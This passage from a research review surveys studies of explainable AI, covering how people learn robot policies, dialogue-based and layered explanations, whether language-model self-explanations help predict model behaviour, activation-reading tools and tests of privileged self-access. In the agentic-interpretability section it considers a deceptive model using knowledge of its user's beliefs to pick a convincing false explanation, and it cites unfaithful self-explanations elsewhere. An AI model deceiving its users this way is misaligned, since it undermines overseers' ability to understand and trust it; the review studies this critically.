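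Lee and colleagues taught 206 participants about robots in two settings. One group saw a fixed series of demonstrations. A second group also took short tests and saw the right answer when they made a mistake. A third group got further demonstrations and tests aimed at whatever they had misunderstood. All groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, and all then predicted the robot's path in six new situations. The researchers measured regret, or how much worse the predicted path was than the robot's best path.

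Average regret was 0.42 with the fixed series, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the fully adapted sequence. The 43 percent reduction from the first to the last was statistically significant and came mainly from the harder of the two settings. Everyone faced new situations at the end, so the reduction can't simply be due to familiarity with the test items.

But the adapted sequence also gave people practice at predicting the robot, which the fixed series did not. The middle group got this practice without the extra help, and its average fell about 70 percent of the way from the fixed group's to the adapted group's. It did not differ significantly from either, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting the explanations and how much from having to predict. The groups rated their own understanding similarly.

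The demonstration that is most informative to an ideal learner is not always the best one to start with. In an earlier study by the same team, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), demonstrations that differed strongly from what people expected made them better at difficult tests but worse at easy ones, possibly because the first few were too surprising to follow.

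### Separating learning from practice, fatigue and forgetting

To measure what each further explanation adds, a study has to rule out everything else that changes from round to round. Researchers could assign people at random to four groups:

- one that sees a new explanation in every round
- one that sees the first explanation again in every round
- one that takes the same tests without any explanations
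- one that sees all the explanations but takes no test until the end

The second group gets as much reading and practice as the first, but no new information. The contribution of a new explanation is therefore the difference between the two groups' progress:

contribution in round k = (change since round k − 1 with a new explanation) − (change since round k − 1 with the repeated one)

Suppose accuracy rises from 68 to 74 percent between the first and second rounds in the first group, and from 68 to 71 percent in the second group. The second explanation contributed 3 points, the difference between the first group's 6-point gain and the second group's 3-point gain. The group without explanations shows how much people improve through practice alone, and the last group shows whether people learned from the tests themselves.

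Baer and colleagues came close to such a comparison in their study with highlighted curves. During practice, only the group with fully correct highlights rose reliably above chance, which it did by the seventh curve. The other groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone can't explain the difference. The study can't show how much each further example added, because no group stopped getting highlights partway through.

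Each round also needs new test items of equal difficulty. Researchers can prepare several sets and rotate them, so that every set appears equally often in every round. If they reuse one set, as Yeung and colleagues did, they can't tell learning about the model from familiarity with the items. If the items get harder, they can't tell whether a change across rounds comes from learning or from the added difficulty. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) reports that the advantage of its written explanations over two simpler displays grew across five route-planning scenarios, and suggests that participants were learning to use them. But the later scenarios were also more complex and involved more vehicles, so the explanations may have been more useful there.

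Studies should also vary the order of the explanations between participants. In the loan example, B adds 12.5 points when shown first and 25 when shown last, so a study that uses only one order can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its position.

Such a study would have to be large. With twelve new items per round, luck alone makes a guesser's accuracy change by about 20 points (one standard deviation) from one round to the next. Researchers would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a contribution of 10 points, and more than 700 in each to detect one of 3 points. Using more items per round would reduce these numbers but tire people more quickly.

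To measure fatigue, researchers could give a random half of each group a break before the later rounds. If scores are higher after the break, tiredness had kept people from showing some of what they had learned. To measure forgetting, researchers could include items in every round that require only the first explanation, and let some participants look back at it. If scores on these items drop among those who can't look back, that would show that people forget earlier explanations as they receive new ones.

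In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested people on robots like those in Lee and colleagues' study, once immediately after a lesson and again 24 to 36 hours later. During the lesson, some people only predicted the robot's path, some also explained their reasoning, and some corrected mistaken paths. On average, the last two groups got slightly more answers right on the second test than on the first, and the first group got slightly fewer. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the differences were far from significant, and only 30 of the 39 participants came back. Five of the 13 people who had explained their reasoning did not return, compared with two from each of the other groups. Regret had also fallen most in the group that explained their reasoning, so the apparent improvement may partly reflect who returned.

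## Dialogue, layered detail and the order of explanations

Software for inspecting models often puts many explanations on one screen and lets the user choose what to read. Designers can also show them in a fixed order, provide them on request, or start with a simple explanation and add detail later. A given set of explanations gives an ideal reasoner the same total information in any order, by the chain rule. If one arrangement works better than another, the difference must come from what real users read, remember and believe.

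### A fixed series of explanations

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, argue that a single explanation shows only one aspect of a model and is easy to misread. A later version of their paper tests this with 30 data-science practitioners, most of them students. The participants audited a model that predicted whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 would develop acute kidney injury. For each of 12 patients, they judged whether the model's prediction was right, and they could change their answer as explanations accumulated over three screens:

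- The first screen showed a feature attribution.
- The second added a plot of how the prediction would change with the most important input.
- The third added an attribution from another method and a plot for a second input.

The model was wrong about six of the patients. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of participants who correctly judged the prediction. Confidence is the percentage who answered "definitely" instead of "rather" or "I don't know", whether or not they were right.

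| | Accuracy, screen 1 | Screen 2 | Screen 3 | Confidence, screen 1 | Screen 2 | Screen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 patients | 52.2 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| Patient 3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Patient 4 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Patient 8 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| Patient 12 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

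Both averages rose significantly from the first screen to the third, but most of the gain in accuracy came with the second. The third screen added two more explanations, and accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. But participants named these explanations as the greatest influence on their judgment more often than anything else they had seen.

Participants sometimes became more confident without becoming more accurate. After the second screen, 13 of the 30 participants were definite about patient 8, but only two of the 30 were right, so at least 11 were both definite and wrong. For patient 12, the number of correct answers rose from three to 16 after the second screen and fell to ten after the third, while confidence fell throughout. Between the second and third screens, confidence rose for eight patients, but accuracy rose for only three of them. Over the whole series, the changes in accuracy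 and confidence have a correlation of about −0.37. With 12 patients, that could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that participants became more confident where they had improved.

The average gain in accuracy may also be overstated. No group looked at the first screen three times, so some of the gain may come from people reconsidering their answers. "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, and its share fell from 12.8 to 5.2 percent. If the people who stopped giving this answer had guessed instead, accuracy would have risen by nearly 4 points. Finally, three experts chose these 12 patients from 24 because the experts agreed most about what their explanations showed, so these explanations were probably clearer than those a working auditor would see.

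### Letting users choose the questions

In a dialogue, the user can skip what she already knows. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps users predict a model that classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. One group chose questions from a menu, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and read the answers in a chat window. The other group got a written report with all the available answers.

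Participants first guessed the incomes of several people without help. In the learning phase, they saw the model's output for a person, studied the explanations, and predicted its output for a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they predicted without explanations the model's outputs for the people from the first phase. Mindlin and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each item.

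The two groups did not differ significantly at the start. At the end, the dialogue group, which had chosen its questions, predicted the model better (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would do better than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 65 percent of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were in their final predictions.

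The people who read the report did worse than those who used the chat, even though they had more information. The report contained everything the chat could have told anyone, but its readers may have skimmed it or missed the important parts. The groups did equally well during the learning phase, when they had just seen the explanations, so the dialogue seems to have helped mainly with what people could still use later.

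It is less clear which feature of the dialogue helped. People in the dialogue group read less at a time, chose what to read, and had to think of a question first. To separate these effects, researchers could add a group that watches a replay of someone else's dialogue, reading the same answers in the same order without choosing them.

Mindlin and colleagues also analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited, 53 in the dialogue group and 54 in the report group. They excluded some people for inattention or haste, and others for justifying a final prediction by "work-life balance", an attribute that the researchers had added at random and that the explanations consistently presented as the least important. People who cited this attribute may not have been paying attention, but they may also have read the explanations and misunderstood them. Excluding people who misunderstood removes failures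 of the kind the trial was meant to measure.

The people who improved most asked more questions and usually began with the most important attributes before exploring single ones. This comparison covers only 15 people who improved a lot and 15 who did not improve. More motivated people may have asked more questions, so the comparison does not show that starting with an overview is best. Both groups rated answers to "what if this attribute changed?" as the least useful, although those who improved most had asked for them more often.

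*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim for dialogue, but its evidence is weaker. It describes a chat system that explains text classifiers, and reports that people predict a model more reliably from a dialogue than from one-off explanations. Ten students first rated single answers, calling 62.5 percent of the written reasons helpful but only 27 percent of the counterfactuals. Six people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, then predicted a classifier's outputs for nine texts each. They saw different types of explanation in random order, and after each one they could either guess or ask for another.

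Participants saw about four explanations before guessing the model's output. Their accuracy ranged from 84 percent in dialogues that included an adversarial example (a small change to the text that makes the model err) to 95 percent in those that included a written reason. Nobody predicted from a single explanation or from none, so the study has no baseline for these figures. Without any explanation, someone who knew the right answers would have matched one of the classifiers about 81 percent of the time and another about 72 percent.

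The figures can't be used to rank the types of explanation either, because participants who saw a written reason had usually seen several other explanations too. The written reasons could also leak the label, because a separate language model wrote them after seeing the classifier's output.

### Adding detail to a rule the user already knows

A series of explanations might be easier to remember if each one builds on the last. Suppose a loan officer learns one list of weights for small loans and another for large ones. If the second list is the first with two changes, she has to remember only the first list and the changes, rather than all the numbers in two unrelated lists. If she forgets the changes, she can still use the first list to make a rough prediction for a large loan.

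Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested this idea with a model of house prices that was too complicated to show directly. They approximated it with a fixed amount plus weights for four facts about a house, such as its living area, and compared four ways of doing this. "Large" means at least 2,500 square feet. The last column shows how far the approximation was from the model's price on average, so smaller numbers mean more correct explanations.

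| Explanation | Numbers to learn | Average gap from the model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all houses | 5 | $68,400 |
| Separate rules for ordinary and large houses | 10 | $48,500 |
| One rule, plus adjustments for large houses | 5, plus the adjustments | $53,800 |
| A new rule for each house (LIME) | 5 for every house | $32,400 |

The fitting procedure penalised every departure from the basic rule, which kept the adjustments few and small but made the incremental explanation slightly less correct than two separate rules.

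The experiment had 160 participants, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. In each of 30 rounds, they predicted the price the model would give without an explanation, predicted it again with one, and then saw the model's actual output. At the end, they tried to recall the weights.

With a single rule for all houses, people's unaided predictions were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups combined. The extra detail helped, even though people had more to learn. Matching the model more closely did not always help. The LIME rules were by far the closest to the model, but people who had studied them predicted the prices of large houses less accurately than people who had learned either two separate rules or one rule with adjustments. LIME's rule changes with every house, so users can apply little of what they learn from one house to the next.

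The data hardly support the idea that building on an earlier rule reduces the load on memory. People recalled the fixed amount slightly better with the adjustments than with two separate rules, but the difference was not significant, and recall of most of the other numbers did not differ between any of the groups. These two groups also predicted the model equally well. The measurable advantage was in speed, as people who had learned one rule, with or without adjustments, took about 47 seconds to make an unaided prediction, compared with about 56 seconds for the other two groups.

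A benefit for memory might still appear under harder conditions. Bo and colleagues used only two kinds of house, showed participants the explanations 30 times, and did not test them again after a delay. With ten kinds of house, users would have to remember 50 numbers for separate rules, but only 23 for a basic rule with two adjustments for each of the other nine kinds. The participants may also have been better with numbers than most users, since another 336 people had failed the screening questions.

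### Detail on request

Another way to layer detail is to hide it until the user asks for it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, based this proposal on a system that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a meter with the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Both used the same model, which added up weights for individual words.

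Before trying the system, the 74 people in their first study expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After using each version to write about an emotional experience, exactly half preferred the coloured words and half preferred the plain meter, which gave less information. Some found the colours distracting. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the meter did so because they overestimated the model, thinking it considered the whole context of their writing when neither version did.

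In interviews with twelve students, accurate details sometimes looked like errors. The model treated "I" as slightly negative, in line with research that links frequent use of the word to low mood, but several students thought it should be neutral. Others assumed the rating was the ratio of green words to red ones and were puzzled when a mostly green text got a negative score. One of them worked out that a few strong words such as "upset" could outweigh many mild ones.

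Springer and Whittaker therefore suggest starting with the overall rating and a button that asks how the system calculated it. The first press would show a one-sentence explanation, the second the few most influential words, and further presses the remaining words and details of the model. Users who want only a rough idea could stop early. The design is plausible, but they did not build and test the full sequence, and neither study measured whether people could predict the ratings. A user with a false idea of the system may also see no reason to press the button, since the people who thought the meter understood context were satisfied with it.

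A companion experiment with 41 people helps explain the mixed reactions. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, randomly gave each person one version of the system and compared its rating of the text with the writer's own. Among people who saw only the meter, perceived accuracy was strongly related to the mismatch between the two ratings (a correlation of −0.90). Among people who saw coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18.

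The colours made the system seem less accurate when the ratings agreed, because people noticed individual words it had misjudged. They made it seem more accurate when the ratings clearly disagreed, because people could see what it was doing. In Springer and Whittaker's fitted equation, the effect reverses at a mismatch of about 1.3 points on their rating scale. Perceived accuracy does not measure understanding, since someone who loses confidence in a system after seeing its mistakes may have learned something true about it.

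### First impressions

The model behavior users see before they read an explanation can also affect how they interpret the explanation. Nourani and others (2021) studied this as a form of anchoring. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too readily and made significantly more errors. People who saw its weaknesses first made significantly fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated its abilities. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* cites an earlier experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect outputs affected people's mental models and performance more than the explanations did.

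If early examples have this much influence, a study of explanations can get a misleading result just because the first few happened to be easy for the model. This is another reason to vary the order of examples between participants.

People who saw the system's weaknesses early made fewer errors, but they didn't necessarily have a better mental model. They also underestimated the system, which suggests that at least part of the effect was general distrust. Only a comparison of d′ between the two groups could show whether they had also become better at recognising bad outputs.

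Always showing the weaknesses first would therefore be a risky response. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether a debugging exercise would help people judge an AI system's performance and rely on it appropriately. The results did not support the paper's hypotheses, and the paper warns that presenting a system's weaknesses may anchor users and lead them to rely on the system too little. The study does not show whether a different exercise would work.

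### A model that teaches its user

In all of these arrangements, the designer prepares the explanations in advance. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose giving the model this job instead. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model works out what its user understands over a multi-turn conversation and uses this to help the user understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal workings. A language model that detected a misunderstanding could offer another example without being asked.

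Kim and colleagues expect language models to develop concepts that people don't have, and they hope conversation can teach people some of these concepts. Otherwise, as the models improve, people may understand less and less of what the models do.

The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that it may sacrifice completeness for interactivity, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work where a model might be deceptive. The risk is greater than with a misleading chart, because a model that has information about its user's beliefs can use it to choose a false explanation she would find convincing. Even without deception, a model might learn to give explanations that feel clear whether or not they improve understanding. In the trial by Mindlin and colleagues, people's sense of understanding did not indicate which group had learned more, so a model that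 relied on its users' satisfaction to judge its explanations could easily go wrong.

Kim and colleagues also expect evaluation to be hard because the user's responses are part of the method, which they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two people who ask different questions get different explanations, so researchers have no single fixed text to evaluate. They can still test whether each person predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. People misled by the model would tend to do badly, but only if the test included inputs on which the model behaves differently from how it explained itself. Researchers could also test whether adapting to the individual helped by comparing these users with a group that read transcripts of other people's conversations.

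The trials described so far offer only indirect evidence for the proposal. In Mindlin and colleagues' trial, the user chose the questions and the system did not model the user. They also cite one study in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took more time and reduced satisfaction, and another in which adaptive explanations did not consistently work better than fixed ones. Lee and colleagues' adaptive lessons about a simulated robot worked better than a fixed series, but the lessons were chosen by a separate program that had been given the robot's exact objectives. A language model that teaches people about itself would first need an accurate account of its own behaviour.

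## Whether explanations of language models help anyone predict them

One way to test a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues introduced this test for written explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled her. They concluded that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled readers in this way, and that the explanations people found more plausible were no less misleading.

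Mayne and colleagues point out that this early test did not include a comparison condition without explanations. Later studies added one, and their results conflict. Most also use language models instead of people to make the predictions, so they mainly show whether explanations help one model predict another.

### Self-explanations of decisions about real cases

Some of the most favourable results come from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave a company, or whether a car should swerve into one group of pedestrians to spare another. Simulators predicted a model's answer to one case from its answer to the other, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

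The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models. The table shows five of them, with accuracy averaged over five simulators and NSG as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
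| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models wrote the least helpful explanations, but above a modest size, bigger models did not consistently write better ones. The subject mattered more than model size, with NSG averaging 42.8 percent across all the models for diabetes but only 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices had an NSG of −30.4 percent, so simulators predicted those choices better without the explanations.

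In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues found that in roughly 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Some of those predictions would have been wrong without the explanation, so the figures probably overstate how often it caused the error.

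Models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and found that a simulator that always knew each model's most likely answer could have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG was about 35 percent for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

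Some of the gain may come from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too many changes when they had no explanations. As a simulator, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20.4 percent. Its overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If answers stayed the same in two-thirds of the pairs, the drop in false changes would by itself add about 12 points (18.4 × ⅔), enough to account for the whole gain. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer seem well founded, without conveying how the model weighs one fact against another.

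Simulators that predicted well without explanations gained less from them. The three weakest started between 65 and 68 percent and gained 11 to 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started between 78 and 79 percent and gained about 5. The better simulators had less room to improve, but they also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, with an NSG of about 23 percent compared with 33 to 36 percent for the other three.

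### What people gained

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is unusual in testing people as well as simulators. Its 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, with and without its explanation, and predicted its answer to a follow-up. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

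A gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a somewhat larger gain. But volunteers judging by their own confidence would have thought they had learned much more. Some of that extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time.

The reasons volunteers gave suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. An explanation seemed to mislead volunteers when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the next answer. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and took it as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work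 dangerous.

The simulators appeared to gain far more than the volunteers. Averaged over the kinds of follow-up question, explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points and the stronger one's by 15 to 16. However, without explanations, the weaker simulator scored only 40.5 percent even on follow-ups that included helpful facts, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is probably because simulators could decline to predict, since the study separately reports how often they guessed. If declining counted as an error, part of the gain came from guessing more often.

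The simulators were also a poor substitute for the volunteers. On questions both groups answered, their predictions matched only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A large gain for a simulator is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

Unlike the simulators in Mayne and colleagues' study, these tended to stick too closely to the model's original answer. When that answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, GPT-4's explanations made the simulators 20 to 30 points less likely to repeat it. Explanations therefore don't shift every simulator's predictions in the same direction, which counts against the idea that they only make the first answer seem more solid.

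### Highlighted evidence and step-by-step reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put feature attributions into words to compare them with self-explanations. They gave GPT-5 mini a small language model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage, with or without an explanation, and had it predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. They did this for three small models. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, as a range across the three models.

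| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| A reason written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Highlighted evidence reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to +0.6 |

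GPT-5 mini did worse when given the most influential sentence and that sentence's most influential words than when given the sentence alone. But giving it the three most influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Rewording the evidence to make it more fluent removed most of the benefit.

One of Hong and Roth's examples suggests why an explanation of one answer can help so much with a question about something else in the passage. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would give a date. After seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, which included the mismatch, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. GPT-5 mini had learned something about the passage that it had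 missed, and perhaps something about how readily the model declines to answer.

If the reasoning mainly conveyed facts about the passage, it should also help GPT-5 mini predict other models, and it did. Llama 3 8B's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which model GPT-5 mini was predicting.

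The ranking in the table may not hold for other tasks. With the yes-or-no questions, step-by-step reasoning and reasons written afterwards helped simulators about equally. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped more than the models' reasoning, which was five times as long on average.

### Testing explanations of unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations on a harder kind of case, and found no benefit. They wanted behaviour that arises in ordinary use and whose causes nobody had planted. To find it, they built a pipeline called CHIVE, which has four steps:

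1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, it collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
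4. A language model acts as judge and scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with the parameters "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 answers, compared with about 57 percent for "upper" and "lower". Gemma had apparently inferred the range from the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

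Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out everything in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each edit worth trying. After dropping claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't reproduce, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

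A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three activation-reading tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen position in the text.
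- A sparse autoencoder gives short labels for the patterns active at that position.

The table shows how well three predictors separated true claims from false ones. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
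| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried different numbers of calls and positions with Opus 4.8, and had another model spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but found no improvement. They got the same result when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, with or without step-by-step reasoning. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

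### Why the tools did not help

Each tool led the predictor, Opus 4.8, to change its verdict on 8 to 16 percent of claims, usually to predict that the edit would make no difference. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. In signal-detection terms, its sensitivity hardly changed (d′ went from about 1.26 to 1.21), but its threshold for predicting an effect rose (c went from about 0.02 to 0.27).

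The tool sometimes revealed something useful. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change this recommendation if the prompt included a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the tool's descriptions suggested that Gemma was representing the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so Opus 4.8 lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25. Adding the reminder did not change the recommendation.

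In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. But the tool described examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, Opus had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

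The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). The predictor therefore had to infer causes from which concepts appeared close together.

Weaker hints were common but mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. The judge found at least one supporting hint for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. The number of hints gave some information about whether a claim was true, scoring 0.60 by itself. A prediction from the conversation scored 0.77 on these claims, and adding the number of hints improved that score by only 0.001.

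Despite these results, activations may contain the necessary information, and better tools might extract it. It might also be found only in the model's weights. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score without running the edit, because some effects may be impossible to foresee.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the type of explanation, the task, the baseline and the strength of the predictor. The type of explanation can't fully account for the conflict, because Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations. Qwen3-8B's explanations of its own unexpected behaviour did not help the five simulators, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations from the same model had an NSG of 29 percent.

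Stronger predictors tend to gain less, which probably contributed to the null result for the tools, but it doesn't explain why weaker simulators also gained nothing from Qwen's ordinary self-explanations. A high baseline doesn't seem to explain the tools' null result either. A score of about 0.81 leaves room for improvement, and in the tests with step-by-step reasoning, the tools still didn't help on the claims the predictor had been unsure about.

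The task is the most likely cause. A heart patient's record contains only a handful of facts, so an explanation can cover most of those that matter. A long conversation contains many possible causes, and a short explanation may leave out the one that a particular edit changes. The behaviour also differed, because CHIVE selects answers that seem strange. A conventional medical explanation is probably close to the truth when a model calls a patient high-risk because he has chest pain, but a conventional explanation is probably wrong when a model misreads a function because of its parameter names.

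Results in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) fit this account. One set of tests included only related questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer. On two datasets, reading the model's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by just 1.5 points before any training. Explanations may therefore be more useful when a model behaves much as another model would expect than when its behaviour is surprising. A cleaner test would compare ordinary and surprising answers using the same models, simulators and types of explanation.

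### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

If most of the benefit comes from ordinary reasoning about a case, then one model's explanation should also help a simulator predict a different model that gave the same answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping explanations between models from different families. The table shows the NSG for each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
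|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. The remaining difference was small but consistent, between half a point and a little over one point of accuracy, assuming the baselines were similar to those in the main experiment.

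Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model has information about itself that an outside observer can't get. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. When Mayne and colleagues changed the employee's education and length of service, the two models disagreed. All five simulators predicted correctly with the model's own explanation and wrongly with the other model's.

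But this comparison doesn't show that the explanations came from privileged access. The other model was explaining its own answer and had never studied the model that the simulators were predicting. An outsider who had seen hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might also have noticed how much weight it gives to length of service. To demonstrate privileged access, researchers need to show that a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence does.

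Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. On some tasks, the first model predicted itself better than the second did. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the claims from CHIVE, using Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about itself and the other model on the same claims. In both cases, the other model did just as well as the model the claims were about.

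Training considerably improved the models' predictions of themselves, which roughly matched those of Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen only the conversation. But an outsider could learn the same thing from the same examples, so the models had probably learned general patterns in their behavior, not how to inspect their own internal states.

The evidence conflicts even for simpler tasks. In some experiments, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and ask the model whether it would answer differently without the hint. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in this setting. Li, Guo and colleagues reported finding it in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues later did.

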